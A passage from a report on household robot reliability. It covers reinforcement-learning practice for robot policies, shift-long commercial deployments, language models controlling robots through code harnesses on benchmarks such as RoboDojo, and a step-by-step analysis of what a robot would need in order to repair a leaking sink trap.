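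If the network estimates 1,000 steps before a 50-step movement and 900 after it, the advantage is 1,000 − 900 − 50 = 50, so the movement was good. If the shirt slides off the table and the estimate rises to 1,400, the advantage is −450. During training, each movement carries the label "Advantage: positive" if its advantage passes a threshold and "Advantage: negative" if it doesn't. Human corrections always count as positive. When the robot is working, the company always gives the policy the positive label, as it does with π0.7's quality labels.

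The company started from a model that it had already fine-tuned on demonstrations of each task, then added one or more rounds of practice.

| Task | Time limit | Result after practice |
|---|---|---|
| Fold a T-shirt or shorts from a basket | 200 seconds | Over 90% after one round of 300 attempts |
| Make a double espresso on a professional machine | 200 seconds | Over 90%, with about half as many failures as before |
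| Assemble a cardboard box, label it and stack it | 600 seconds | About 90% each for folding and labelling |
| Fold a button-up shirt | 500 seconds | Below 90%, with about half as many failures as before |
| Fold one orange T-shirt with the collar facing up | 200 seconds | 97% after two rounds of 600 attempts |

Practice also more than doubled the number of espressos and button-up shirts the robot completed per hour. In longer runs, the robot made espresso for 13 hours and folded laundry in a home for more than two hours without interruption. The laundry run matters most for household robots because both the clothes and the home were new to the robot, but two hours in one home is a short test.

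Halving the failures is a large gain for one method, but dependable household work requires several halvings. Raising the success rate from 90 to 99 percent means cutting failures tenfold, which takes more than three halvings. Amin and colleagues give little reason to expect each round to halve failures again. On T-shirts and shorts, the first round raised the success rate above 90 percent, and the second mainly made the robot faster.

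The earlier policy often folded the orange T-shirt with the collar facing down when it started from one particular position. Practice removed most of that error without any human corrections, but it took 1,200 attempts, and someone had to lay the shirt out again each time. A family that folds ten T-shirts a week would need more than two years to supply that many attempts. A company with robots in 1,000 such homes could collect them in a day, as long as it had a way to tell good folds from bad ones. This is a strong argument for selling robots before they are fully reliable, although early customers would have to put up with their mistakes.

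The website Live in the Future reports that Physical Intelligence's next model, π0.7, matched the earlier specialist policies at making coffee, folding laundry and assembling boxes. This single general model had acquired the skills that the specialists learned through practice, so a household robot may not need a separately trained policy for every chore.

Other teams report similar improvements from lower starting points. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), a policy improved through trial and error with feedback from a world model. Its average success rate over four real tasks rose from 43 to 75 percent, with the largest gain, from 33 to 83 percent, on a task with a cup. *CARE* (2026) focuses on recovery and trains a policy on short corrective movements for particular types of error. It raised one VLA's success rate from 31 to 50 percent over four long two-armed tasks, with 100 trials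 of each. These gains are useful, but a policy that fails half the time is still in the middle range of success rates, where improvement comes most easily.

A robot can also become more reliable by asking for help. In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the policy estimates how uncertain it is about its next movement and calls on an expert when the uncertainty passes a threshold. The researchers set the threshold to reach a chosen success rate, and the system reached it in 11 of 12 settings, with 78.9 percent against a target of 80 in the other. Asking equally often but at random moments gave a success rate 6.5 points lower, so the uncertainty estimate was somewhat useful for deciding when to ask. The policy asked most often on the long tasks, where it was weakest. In a home, the expert would be a remote operator or the resident, and a resident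 who had to answer questions all evening might save little effort by using the robot.

### Robots that work whole shifts

Some robots already work for hours at a time in businesses. In May 2026, Figure streamed its humanoids sorting packages beside a conveyor belt. TechRepublic's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo* reports that the company planned an eight-hour run and continued because nothing had failed. Three robots took turns, and by 22 May they had worked for 200 hours and handled about 249,560 packages, according to Noqta's *Figure AI's F.03 Humanoids Cross 200 Hours of Nonstop Package Sorting* (2026).

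That comes to one package every three seconds for more than eight days, which is impressive evidence that the machines are durable. It is weaker evidence that they are accurate, because *Figure AI Ran Its Robots Nonstop for 8 Days* notes that the stream did not show the error rate or how often a person had to step in. An investor quoted in humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream* said that the conveyor was a loop carrying the same packages repeatedly.

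Errors also don't multiply in sorting, because a mistake with one package doesn't make the next any harder. The same is true of folding napkins. The company Dyna claims a 99.4 percent success rate for folding napkins and linens in 24-hour runs without human intervention, according to Cents, a supplier to the laundry trade. At that rate, a laundry would have to refold about one napkin in 167, and a household that wanted 20 napkins folded without a mistake would get them 89 percent of the time.

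Company records that count human help are more informative. Physical Intelligence (2026) published results from two partners that run its π0.6 model for paying customers. Ultra's robots packed online orders for a full shift at 96.4 percent autonomy. If that is a share of working time, a person was in control for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. Weave's robots fold clothes in a San Francisco laundromat. When Physical Intelligence included Weave's recordings in the model's general training, interventions per load fell by half and repeated missed grasps fell by 42 percent.

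Both companies had remote staff ready to step in, and both used the corrections as training data. Physical Intelligence has since opened its models to other robot makers. According to its announcement, *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), those makers faced problems ranging from inside-out garments to ingredients that fell off a scoop, but all improved their robots in the same way. They recorded demonstrations, trained a model, tested it, and used the failures to choose what to record next. The announcement gives no success rates.

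This loop works well for a business because its robot repeats one job all day at the same station. A laundromat robot may fold more shirts in a week than a family does in a year, so even a rare mistake soon happens often enough to train away. A household robot does many more chores with far fewer repetitions, and each chore has rare mistakes of its own. In February 2026, for example, Weave launched Isaac 0, a stationary robot that folds laundry in customers' homes. Remote specialists still take over when it gets stuck, according to eWeek's *Weave’s $8K Laundry Robot Still Needs Human Help*.

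## Language models that control robots by writing code

A *robot-use agent* is a general-purpose language model that operates a robot by writing code, calling tools or issuing motion commands. Learned policies usually need recordings of each chore, but these agents don't. In the autumn of 2026 they overtook the best learned policies on several benchmarks, though they are several times slower, and a hard task can cost more than $100 in model use.

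### One turn of the loop

To control a robot, a language model needs a *harness*, the software that shows it camera images and carries out its commands. *HexaShell* (Gao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) provides one with only 14 tools. Four move the robot, five find and measure objects, and five report on the robot and the task. The model writes a few lines of Python that use these tools, reads the results, then writes the next few lines.

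In one simulated task, the robot had to put bottles into a dustbin. The model used a separate image program, SAM 3, to find everything in the head camera's picture that matched the word "bottle", and the program returned four outlines. A geometry routine then used the outlines to locate the bottles. An outline in one picture confines an object to a cone of space in front of that camera, and the overlap of the cones from two cameras gives its position. Two cameras could see one of the bottles, so the routine located it to within 2 millimetres. Only the head camera could see another, so the routine returned a suggested position for a wrist camera to get a second view. The model moved the arm there, located the bottle to within 3 millimetres and grasped it.

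Before moving an arm, the model can request a dry run, which checks whether the arm can reach the spot and how close it would come to the other arm. After the movement, the tool reports the outcome, such as whether the gripper is holding anything. If the arm stalls or loses its grip, the harness stops the rest of the code, and the model has to look again before it continues. In a typical episode, the model measured objects 16 times.

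These measurements matter because language models judge distances in images poorly, and most movements need to be accurate to about a centimetre. A VLA has to learn from recordings both where things are and how to reach them.

### From Code as Policies to direct control

Language models were first used in robotics as planners that chose from a list of skills engineers had already written or trained. In 2022, Code as Policies instead had the model write a whole program, which could look for objects and react to what it found. The model could not change the program while it was running.

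Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Make Code as Policy Great Again*, gave two models the same robot tools for five simulated tasks, including folding clothes and pouring liquid into a cup. The models succeeded in 24 percent of 50 attempts when they wrote the whole program in advance, and in 56 percent when they chose each tool after seeing the result of the last one.

By 2026 the strongest models could also choose the arm's next position without a ready-made skill. Dong, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Embodied Agents*, trace this ability to tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5. Papers on robot-use agents rose from about 1 percent of new robotics papers early in the year to 4.5 percent in October.

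Many current harnesses let the model choose positions itself but also write short programs for routine steps. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (Si, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which code can approach an object, attempt a grasp only if the approach worked, and retry, all without calling the model again. Compared with an agent that used the same model and tools but called the tools one at a time, the system raised the success rate from 63.1 to 71.7 percent over 700 simulated trials. In trials that both agents completed, it cut the average model cost from $1.63 to $0.74.

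### The rise on RoboDojo

RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks for two arms at a table, provides the clearest record of how fast these agents improved. The tasks include stacking bowls, folding clothes, plugging in a charger and playing tic-tac-toe. The five groups of tasks cover generalisation to changed layouts, precision, long-horizon tasks, memory, and open instructions. The overall success rate is the average of the five groups' rates. A separate track uses real robots.

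In September 2026 the benchmark's own team tested GPT-6 Astra 50 times on every task (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *An Unexpected Robot Policy*). The model received pictures from three cameras, the position of the arms and a short description of the task, and at each turn it named the next target position for a gripper. It succeeded in 22.5 percent of attempts, more than any of the 40 learned policies on the leaderboard. The older GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.9 percent with the same harness, so the result depended heavily on the model.

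It also depended on the harness, as the table of success rates shows. HexaShell used the same GPT-6 Astra.

| Controller | General-isation | Precision | Long-horizon | Memory | Open | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DM0.5, best learned policy in September | 11% | 17% | 20% | 47% | 2% | 19.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, run by Zhang and colleagues | 31% | 4% | 8% | 39% | 31% | 22.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra in HexaShell | 64% | 53% | 55% | 99% | 79% | 69.9% |
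| GPT-6 Astra in HexaShell, with written guidance | 78% | 86% | 83% | 99% | 79% | 85.0% |

With HexaShell's measuring tools, the model's success rate on precision tasks rose from 4 to 53 percent, so it had been failing largely because it lacked good measurements. The harness can't be credited with the whole gain, because Gao and colleagues also set the model to reason for longer.

The guidance in the last row is about a page of text per task. An analysis agent drafts it from the records of earlier attempts, and a person reviews it. The guidance for plugging in a charger is to keep the hand level, because a charger tilted by 3 degrees or more never went in, and to aim 4 millimetres too low, because an arm carrying a load stops short of its target. The model plugged in the charger in 28 of 30 attempts with this guidance, compared with 9 without it. In a task based on mahjong, the model failed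 all 30 attempts without guidance on which tile to place and succeeded in all 30 with it.

Guidance worked better than a large body of code. For an earlier version of HexaShell, GPT-6 Astra wrote its own tools for each task, producing about 78,000 lines of code over 769 rounds of revision. When the team stopped the revisions and reran the tools on the episodes used to develop them, they passed only 36 percent.

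### Which scores are comparable

Gao and colleagues tested HexaShell themselves on RoboDojo's published layouts, with 30 attempts per task. The organisers run the tests for the main leaderboard, usually with three sets of 50 attempts per task on layouts they keep private. Leaderboard scores are therefore fairly comparable with each other, but only roughly comparable with scores that developers measure themselves. For example, Yuan, Zuo and colleagues (2026) report 46.7 percent for GPT-6 Astra in their harness in *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents*, from only 252 attempts in all.

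Agents also differ in how much help they get. According to *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (2026), RoboDojo published rules for agents on 14 November and began marking entries that deviate from the rules with an asterisk and leaving them unranked. Putting a solution guide for the task in the prompt counts as a deviation, and HexaShell's written guidance closely resembles such a guide.

Dong and colleagues compare the leaders on the board in late 2026, leaving out the open-instruction group. HexaShell succeeded 87.5 percent of the time, about twice as often as the best VLA (43.4 percent) and the best WAM (40.9 percent). Leaving out that group favours the learned policies, because even DM0.5 completed only 2 percent of the open tasks in September. Across all five groups, the best learned policy was a WAM from the Chinese company Manifold AI, with 36.05 percent, according to 环球网's *Manifold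 AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026).

In its own tests, HexaShell averaged 86.5 percent across the same four groups with guidance and 67.6 percent without it, so the leaderboard entry probably used guidance. Without guidance, HexaShell's score would be closer to 1.5 times that of the best VLA.

Even so, agents improved quickly. In September, GPT-6 Astra averaged 20.4 percent over those four groups, slightly behind DM0.5 at 23.7 percent. GPT-6 Astra's overall lead at the time came from the open and generalisation tasks. Less than three months later, the best agent's rate had more than quadrupled, while the best learned policy's had nearly doubled.

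Agents also lead on RoboLab, a benchmark of 120 simulated tasks for one arm. An agent ranks first on NVIDIA's leaderboard with 86.0 percent, compared with 49.2 percent for the best VLA and 46.2 percent for the best WAM.

Results on household tasks are more mixed. In the simulated kitchens of RoboCasa365, HexaShell succeeded 59.3 percent of the time without guidance, about the same as Axiom-0, a learned policy trained on kitchen demonstrations. With guidance, HexaShell reached 85.6 percent. It did better than Axiom-0 on multi-step tasks that learned policies had not been trained on, succeeding 61 percent of the time without guidance, against 36 percent for Axiom-0 on the public leaderboard.

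Agents did much worse when they had to control a whole humanoid. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), a simulated robot with 29 joints and three-fingered hands attempted ten tasks. Each model practised a task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then tried the task in ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes and never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano or adding a number on an abacus. But across all the models, only five of 90 attempts to load a single dish into a dishwasher got it into the rack, and no model put any laundry into the washing machine.

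### Minutes and dollars on real robots

Apple researchers have published the most encouraging test on a physical robot. In *On Agentic Manipulation Policies*, Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues (2026) let Claude Opus 5.5 control a single arm at a table, without demonstrations or practice on the tasks. It succeeded in 104 of 108 trials across 12 tasks, such as sorting tools into a bin and nesting cups. A WAM called FLUX 3 Action succeeded in 49 trials and the VLA π0.5 in 30. The comparison slightly favours Claude, because it could clear the arm's error state after a collision and continue, while a similar error ended a learned policy's trial.

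The agent took an average of 280 seconds per success, with the arm moving for 69 seconds and waiting for the model to reason for 211. All three systems put a cube and a banana into a bowl every time, but π0.5 took 26 seconds, FLUX 30 and the agent 182. At the agent's pace on that task, moving ten dishes would take about 15 minutes. That is acceptable while the owner is at work, but Bagherieh and colleagues call such agents "not yet practical".

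Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports on harder tasks. Playground sells robot evaluations and so benefits from interest in them, but the results it reports for current systems are poor. On the hardest tasks in RoboDojo's real-robot track, the best language model fully completes about one in ten. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and $115 of model use.

Most of that time and money goes on failures. If one attempt in ten succeeds, each attempt takes about 3 minutes and costs about $12. A household would still pay for the failures, and $115 for half an hour is $230 an hour, nearly eight times the $30 an hour at which robot cleaning visits start. Ordinary chores should cost less than the hardest benchmark tasks, and Bagherieh and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of a given level of AI capability falls roughly tenfold a year.

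The results are worse outside the laboratory. Robots' Last Exam, a test released in November 2026, is set in ten real workplaces and includes making milk tea and coffee. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both scored zero on handling objects, according to 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026).

### Why software skill carries over only in part

Models that complete a day's programming work often fail to put a dish in a rack. One reason is that a coding agent can run a program, read the error, fix the line and start again from the same point as many times as it needs. As Li, Chi and colleagues (2026) note in *EmbodiedEvo*, editing a robot's program does not undo what the robot has already done. If the robot has dropped and broken a glass, the next program has to deal with the pieces.

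Li and colleagues also measured how much practice in a resettable scene helps. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 8.5 percent of episodes when it first attempted each RoboDojo task with only a description. The team then let it practise on one scene per task, with resets, and save the code and notes it found useful. Using what it had saved, it succeeded in 30.2 percent of episodes in new scenes. To give a robot such practice at home, a resident would have to reset the scene after every attempt, for example by putting the dirty dishes back on the table.

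Even repeating a command is riskier with a robot. A program that gets no reply to an internet request can usually send it again, but if a robot's reply goes missing, the arm may already have moved. Repeating the command could then pour water into a cup that is already full. Yuan and colleagues therefore number every request so that the harness can reject duplicates, and they block further movement until it is clear what happened.

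Software also usually comes with tests that show whether it works. In one group of simulated tasks, Bagherieh and colleagues found that in almost every failure, their agent had judged the task complete and ended the episode. The instructions left out details such as how far a drawer had to open, and people who reviewed the failures mostly found the agent's interpretation reasonable. In a home, the only test is the resident's opinion, which usually comes after the robot has finished.

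Many simulators don't count the time a model spends computing. RoboDojo's clock stops while the model computes, so HexaShell can measure a bottle ten times without using any of its movement allowance. Dong and colleagues describe a case where 55 minutes of computing produced between 8 and 76 seconds of motion. In *ReWeave* (2026), an agent took 26 minutes on average to stack bowls and nearly two hours to push a T-shaped block into position. RoboDojo's arms receive 25 commands a second, so the pushing itself would have taken about 17 seconds.

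In a real kitchen, milk could boil over during those two hours. The delay matters mainly when something is moving. Zhang and colleagues describe GPT-6 Astra missing an object on a moving conveyor. A person also tightens their grip on a slipping glass far faster than a language model can process a new image and reply.

Slips are also HexaShell's most common failure, even with guidance. An object slipped from the fingers in 153 of 1,020 episodes, and the agent completed 46 percent of those, compared with 91 percent of the rest. It never managed to put a set of tools into a toolbox, because a long tool gripped near its middle turned between the fingertips and slid out as the arm rose. In a camera image, a grip that is about to fail can look like a firm one. In the tic-tac-toe task, Li and colleagues saw GPT-6 Astra twice move the gripper to exactly the right place and lift nothing. It first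 held a ring after using a third of its allowed movements, and never completed the board.

Finally, a robot does not move exactly as its code specifies. In the Apple trials, most of the real arm's difficulties were collisions with the table, the walls of a bin or the arm itself. The motion planner used a simplified model of the arm that left out its cables and camera mounts, and small errors in the cameras' calibration shifted every target. The agent sometimes detected that the arm had not reached the expected position, worked out the camera error and corrected for it, which is impressive but takes more time. Zhang and colleagues' tests on physical robots damaged equipment.

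### Training for robots and pairing with faster policies

Despite these obstacles, a robot's skill may not always lag behind the model's skill with software. Playground combines results from many benchmarks into an index, on which an extra 400 points means ten times the odds of outscoring a rival on the same benchmark. Across 21 language models, those better at coding usually rank higher at controlling robots (a rank correlation of 0.81). The newest leading models do much better than this relationship predicts. GPT-6.2 Astra is 382 points above the level its coding scores imply, or about nine times the odds, and Claude Fable 5.2 is 190 points above, or about three times the odds.

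The gains include tasks that need precision. On these, the best system made no measurable progress in the year to August 2026, but its odds rose 21-fold in the next three months. Playground believes that the laboratories have begun to train their models specifically to use robots, though it cannot confirm this from its data. Two other new models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Kimi K3.1 Pro, perform about as well as their coding scores would predict, so general progress alone does not explain the jump.

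In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show that such training works. They trained Qwen3.8-27B, a model with public weights, by trial and error on simulated robot tasks, without demonstrations, and rewarded it only when it completed the whole task. They then gave it control of a real two-armed robot of a type it had never used and asked it to lift objects and to push blocks into a row with a set square. It succeeded in 60 percent of 30 trials, while the original model failed every time. The training did not measurably lower its scores on nine tests of reasoning, coding and vision. The robot tasks were simple, but a laboratory with a much larger model could use the same method.

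Training can improve a model's skill without shortening its pauses, so developers are also trying to consult it less often. Ge and colleagues had one model write tools that each carry out a complete motion, such as picking up an object and placing it elsewhere. A second model only had to choose which tools to use. This cut the average time per episode with GPT-6 Astra from 13.8 to 9.4 minutes and raised its success rate on their five tasks from 16 to 52 percent. Yuan and colleagues have the model plan its next movement while the arm is carrying out the previous one.

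A learned policy can take over even more of the work. Manifold AI says a fast version of its WAM computes each chunk of movement in under 40 milliseconds on a single graphics card, while a language model may reason for several seconds or minutes. If the language model decides what to do and a policy like this carries it out, the robot could move at nearly the policy's speed and still cope with an unusual instruction. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) tested the model alone and with a learned policy on ten RoboDojo tasks, with five attempts at each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 26 percent of the time alone and 48 percent with the policy.

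The learned policy helped most with physical skill. The success rate for folding clothes rose from 40 to 100 percent, and for building a tower from 0 to 60 percent. Sorting objects into classes, which GPT-6 Astra did perfectly alone, fell to 60 percent. With five attempts per task, any one of these changes could be partly luck, but RoboDojo's leaderboard of 30 October fits the pattern. GO-3 Nano Preview, an agent from AgiBot that directs a learned model, had the highest success rate on precision tasks at 76 percent. Q0-Preview, which works without a learned model, led overall but reached 58.5 percent on precision. How much time a language model and a learned policy save together in a home will depend on how often the language model has to stop the policy and check its work.

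## A plumbing repair, step by step

Language models can supply the reasoning needed to fix a leaking waste trap, but most robots lack the sense of touch it requires. The trap is the U-shaped bend in the pipe under a kitchen sink, and the water that sits in it keeps sewer gas out of the room. A ring-shaped nut at each end squeezes a soft washer against the pipe to seal it. When the washer hardens or the nut works loose, water drips into the cupboard. Someone who has done the job before can fix the leak in perhaps half an hour with a bucket, pliers and a cheap washer.

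| Step | What to see and reach | What to feel | What to decide | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the leak | The joint that gets wet first, at the back of a dark cupboard | Damp on a dry tissue | Trap, supply pipe or the sink above | The drip continues |
| Empty the cupboard | Bottles and cloths in front of and behind the pipes | Whether something has caught | What to move | Spilled bleach, a knocked pipe |
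| Close the stop valve | A small handle near the wall | Resistance, then a firm stop | Which way to turn and how hard | A broken valve and a flood |
| Place the bucket | The floor under the trap | Very little | Where the water will fall | A cupful of dirty water in the cupboard |
| Loosen the nuts | Nuts close to the back wall | Whether the nut or the whole pipe is turning | Hand or pliers | A cracked nut, a new leak higher up |
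| Replace the washer | The old washer, often stuck in the joint | Grit, and whether the new one sits flat | Size, and which way round | The joint leaks again |
| Start the thread | Often nothing, because the hand hides it | The threads dropping into each other | Go on or back off | Ruined threads and a new trap |
| Tighten | Nothing useful | Rising resistance | When to stop | A leak if too loose, a crack if too tight |
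| Run the water | Beads of water on the joints | Damp on a tissue | Whether the repair will last | A slow drip that rots the cupboard |

### Working out where the water comes from

Water runs along the underside of a pipe and drips from its lowest point, so the wettest place is often not the leak. To find the leak, a plumber dries everything, runs the tap and presses a tissue to each joint from the top down. There seems to be no published test of a robot doing this. Working out the cause from a resident's description doesn't require a body, so a language model can attempt it.

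The best test of such advice, *Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), covers other kinds of repair. It used 991 Reddit questions about phones, computers and lost data, with reference answers written by technicians. Of six language models, GPT-5.4 did best, scoring 0.84 out of 1 on English questions about data recovery. The score combines correctness, completeness, practicality and safety. Safety was by far the weakest point of some other models, with Claude 4.6, Gemini 3.1 and Qwen 3.6 all scoring below 0.25 on it in phone repair. Even GPT-5.4 sometimes described a technician's repair without making clear where an amateur should stop.

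A smaller version of GPT-5.4 marked the answers, which may have favoured GPT-5.4. Stronger models released since then would probably score higher. The test also allowed only one answer per question, but finding a leak takes several rounds of looking and reporting back.

Chatbots have helped with some home repairs and failed at others. *Claude diagnosed my washing machine problem in minutes* (Sood, 2026) describes a machine with a cryptic error code that seemed ready for replacement until Claude's questions led to the fault. In *AI couldn’t fix Kevin’s water heater*, Tang describes a friend who checked one part after another on a chatbot's advice and finally called a plumber. Tang thinks AI multiplies what its users already know, so those who know little get confident answers they cannot judge. That fits SlashGear's *Even Plumbers Utilize ChatGPT To Perform Their Duties*, in which a plumbing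 company's president uses the chatbot to suggest fixes for complicated water-heater failures, because trained staff can discard a bad suggestion.

Many amateurs also ask AI for help. In February 2025, 23 percent of 2,000 British adults said they had used it to research home maintenance or repairs, most commonly leaking taps and blocked drains, according to HomeServe's *Over 12 million UK adults rely on AI to help them*. The survey also found that 65 percent would call in an expert for peace of mind, though HomeServe sells repairs and so has an interest in that result. In an American survey reported in the Pennsylvania Association of Realtors' *2 in 5 Homeowners Turn to AI for Home Repair Advice*, a quarter named plumbing among the things they commonly ask about. People seem to use AI alongside other help rather than before it. Claims Magazine (2025) reports an Allianz UK survey in which 1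 percent would turn to AI first for jobs around the home, while about half would first call a professional about a water leak. None of these surveys measured whether the repairs worked.

AI can also guide a person through manual tasks. In *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents*, Bellos, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 12 people a headset that showed instructions, tracked their progress and alerted them when they did a step out of order. The tasks were making tea, making two snacks and applying a tourniquet. Each person also did the tasks with paper instructions, and with only a short description of the goal. The team concluded that the AI's guidance improved task completion. The group was small and young, and the room was better lit and more open than the cupboard under a sink.

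In *Lost in Instructions* (2026), blind participants assembled and troubleshot products using instructions that AI had rewritten, and got fewer than half the steps right. The scoring was harsh, since one error made every later step count as wrong. But some of the same problems would occur in places where people cannot see what they are doing, such as under a sink. Several parts felt alike, and apps that describe photographs reported that a picture was cut off without explaining how to take a better one.

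A wrong diagnosis of a leaking trap usually wastes one washer and leaves the trap dripping for another day. The serious danger is advice that leads someone to force a stuck valve or open a supply pipe with the water on.

### The cupboard, the valve and the bucket

To reach a leaking joint, a robot first has to empty the cupboard, which means pulling out single objects from among others that touch them. Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar task in *ContactBench 1.0*, using a real arm with a two-fingered gripper. After training on 100 demonstrations, the VLA π0.5 took a single utensil from a full bin in 16 of 30 attempts. In 47 percent of its attempts, the force at the wrist exceeded 40 newtons, the weight of about 4 kilograms, which could knock a plastic pipe loose.

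Searching by touch has gone better in simulation. *MDF++* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained a world-action model with touch sensors that found, grasped and lifted a cube inside a closed container in 85 percent of 150 attempts. Neither test required the arm to reach through a cupboard door and bend around a waste pipe, and there seem to be no measured results for that.

The next step is to close the stop valve so that no one can run the tap while the pipe is open. This does not stop the leak, because water runs through the trap only when someone uses the sink. Closing the valve is the riskiest step, because it holds back water at mains pressure, and a valve that nobody has touched for ten years may break or start to leak.

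The closest measured task is turning a doorknob, which Xiang and colleagues' four policies did in at least 29 of 30 attempts. The researchers then substituted doors that looked identical but needed a turn of 72 or 80 degrees instead of 60. Three policies succeeded about half as often at 72 degrees and almost never at 80, because they kept turning the knob by the amount they had learned. The fourth, which used touch to correct its movements quickly, turned the knob further and opened the 80-degree door in 53 percent of attempts. When the researchers fitted a knob 5 millimetres narrower, all four policies closed the gripper to the width of the old knob and failed in all ten attempts.

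Valves in ordinary homes differ in these same ways, and in stiffness. Some give no visible sign of which way they turn. *Video Replanning via Latent Embedding Refinement and Rejection-Based Sampling* (2025) includes a tap whose direction the robot can discover only by trying. Trial and error is harmless with a tap but less so with a seized valve. Accidental contact is also a risk. In a simulated test of shutting off a running tap, from *From Instruction to Event* (2026), one failed attempt knocked the handle further open.

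Placing the bucket is the one step that today's robots can probably do reliably, because it resembles the tabletop moves that Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always completed in the Apple trials. Carrying it out half full of dirty water is harder, and ContactBench doesn't cover liquids.

### Loosening a corroded nut

A plumber tries the nut by hand, then with pliers. If the pipe turns with the nut, the plumber holds the pipe still with the other hand, because twisting it can break the seal where it meets the sink. No robot test with measured results seems to include a corroded nut. Xiang and colleagues define a task of tightening a nut with a wrench but did not test any policy on it.

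Turning the nut by hand is most like twisting a bottle cap. *RT²C* (2026) compared eight policies on that task and on screwing in a light bulb. Success ranged from 5 to 60 percent with the cap and from 40 to 90 percent with the bulb. The paper's own policy, which reacts to touch while it moves, did best with the bulb, at 90 percent, but succeeded only 30 percent of the time with the cap. Since one policy's results can differ by 60 points between two such similar movements, a good result on either is weak evidence that a robot could turn a nut covered in limescale.

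Pliers are also difficult because a robot has to hold them firmly enough to push hard with them. *ARTiS* (2026) describes a gripper for taking products apart, with a palm that clamps the tool's handle and fingers that hold or work the other end. Over 30 attempts per tool, it picked the tools up 97 percent of the time, though it picked up one screwdriver only 57 percent of the time. It was less reliable at using them, and never succeeded with the drill. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey of robot hands, recommends putting a many-jointed hand with touch sensors on one arm and a hand that swaps tools quickly on the other. That would suit plumbing well if there is room for both arms in the cupboard.

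### The washer, the thread and the last quarter turn

The new washer is small, thin and flexible, and everything around it is wet. There appear to be no results for robots seating a washer in a pipe joint. Picking one up from a flat surface resembles picking up a thin card, which π0.5 did in 2 of 30 attempts in ContactBench. An older, smaller policy succeeded in 14. Human demonstrators slid the card to an edge or tipped it up with a finger, but the robot often lost contact halfway.

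Next, the robot has to put the pipe back into its fitting. Plugging in a charger also involves a fit that is hidden from view, though the small pins make it harder in one respect. The best policy plugged in the charger in 6 of 30 attempts. The demonstrators had felt around for the holes, but the policies did not learn to do this, even with touch sensors, and often kept pushing against the blocked socket. Better results are possible with more careful measurement. Dong and colleagues cite a language-model agent that used spatial tools to insert a plug with a physical robot.

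Researchers have tested starting the nut more than any other step. A plumber often turns the nut backwards until the threads drop into each other, then forwards. If the nut starts at an angle, the threads cut across one another, which is called *cross-threading* and ruins plastic parts.

On a real arm, the best policies in ContactBench threaded a nut onto a screw in 14 of 30 attempts, or 47 percent. The model that Huang and colleagues trained did so in 92 percent of 150 attempts in simulation, though the tasks and policies differed. Most failures in ContactBench were alignment errors, in which the nut fell off before the threads engaged. The best policy with touch sensors and the best without them each succeeded 14 times, but the one with touch exceeded 40 newtons of force in 83 percent of attempts, compared with 27 percent for the one without.

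None of these rates measures how often a robot cross-threads a nut. *GrOMP* (2025) counts an attempt as successful if the nut cannot be lifted straight off the bolt. A badly cross-threaded nut would usually pass that test and still leak. The bolt was also metal and fixed upright, while the end of a waste pipe may be plastic, point in any direction and move when touched.

Robot-use agents can turn a nut the wrong way. GPT-6 Astra, using Gao and colleagues' harness, had to fasten three nuts in a RoboDojo simulation. Without written guidance it failed 20 times, making 150 of its 474 turns in those runs the wrong way. A nut resting on the tip of the bolt looked much like one screwed down, and their measured heights differed by as little as 2 millimetres. With guidance that listed the two height ranges and included an instruction to push while turning, the agent seated all three nuts in one run,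 in under a quarter of the allowed steps. Similar guidance for waste traps would be easy to write, but the heights would differ from sink to sink.

Tightening depends almost wholly on feel. Overtightening the nut on a trap cracks it, and stopping too early leaves a leak. Robots made both mistakes in ContactBench's task of tightening a screw with an Allen key, a bent bar. π0.5 succeeded in 17 of 30 attempts. The policies without touch often kept turning a screw that was already tight, because it looked the same as a loose one and they had no memory of having finished. The two policies with touch succeeded in only 3 of 60 attempts combined. They tended to stop too early because they mistook the key slipping in the gripper for a tight screw.

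### Checking, and the repair as a whole

The result of a plumbing repair is easier for a robot to check than that of most housework, because when the water runs, a joint is either dry or wet. If a tissue wiped around the joint came away damp, the robot could try again. This check would help robot-use agents, which tend to end a task too early, but there seems to be no published case of a robot performing it. Retrying also can't fix a cracked nut, and some leaks show only hours later.

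If a robot refitted the pipe, started a nut and tightened it at the best rates in ContactBench, it would succeed at all three in about 5 percent of attempts (0.20 × 0.47 × 0.57). This estimate is rough because the parts differ from a trap's. It may also be too high, because a trap has at least two nuts and the researchers had fixed the screws, socket and door to a board so that one arm would be enough. *JARVIS* (2026) had an agent assemble objects from picture manuals, and found that long tasks, execution errors and the agent's unreliable checking of its own work remained substantial problems.

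The closest result to a complete repair comes from industry. In *Maintenance automation* (2025), a robot exchanged a valve and unscrewed a cover to change lubricant, both without human help. It switched between following planned positions, steering by camera and steering by measured force. Engineers had built the sequence from standard movements, which works when they know the machine. The result shows that a robot can do the mechanical part of a valve replacement once someone has dealt with the unfamiliar parts of the job, which make up most of the work in a home the robot hasn't seen before.

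### Robots that work in pipes

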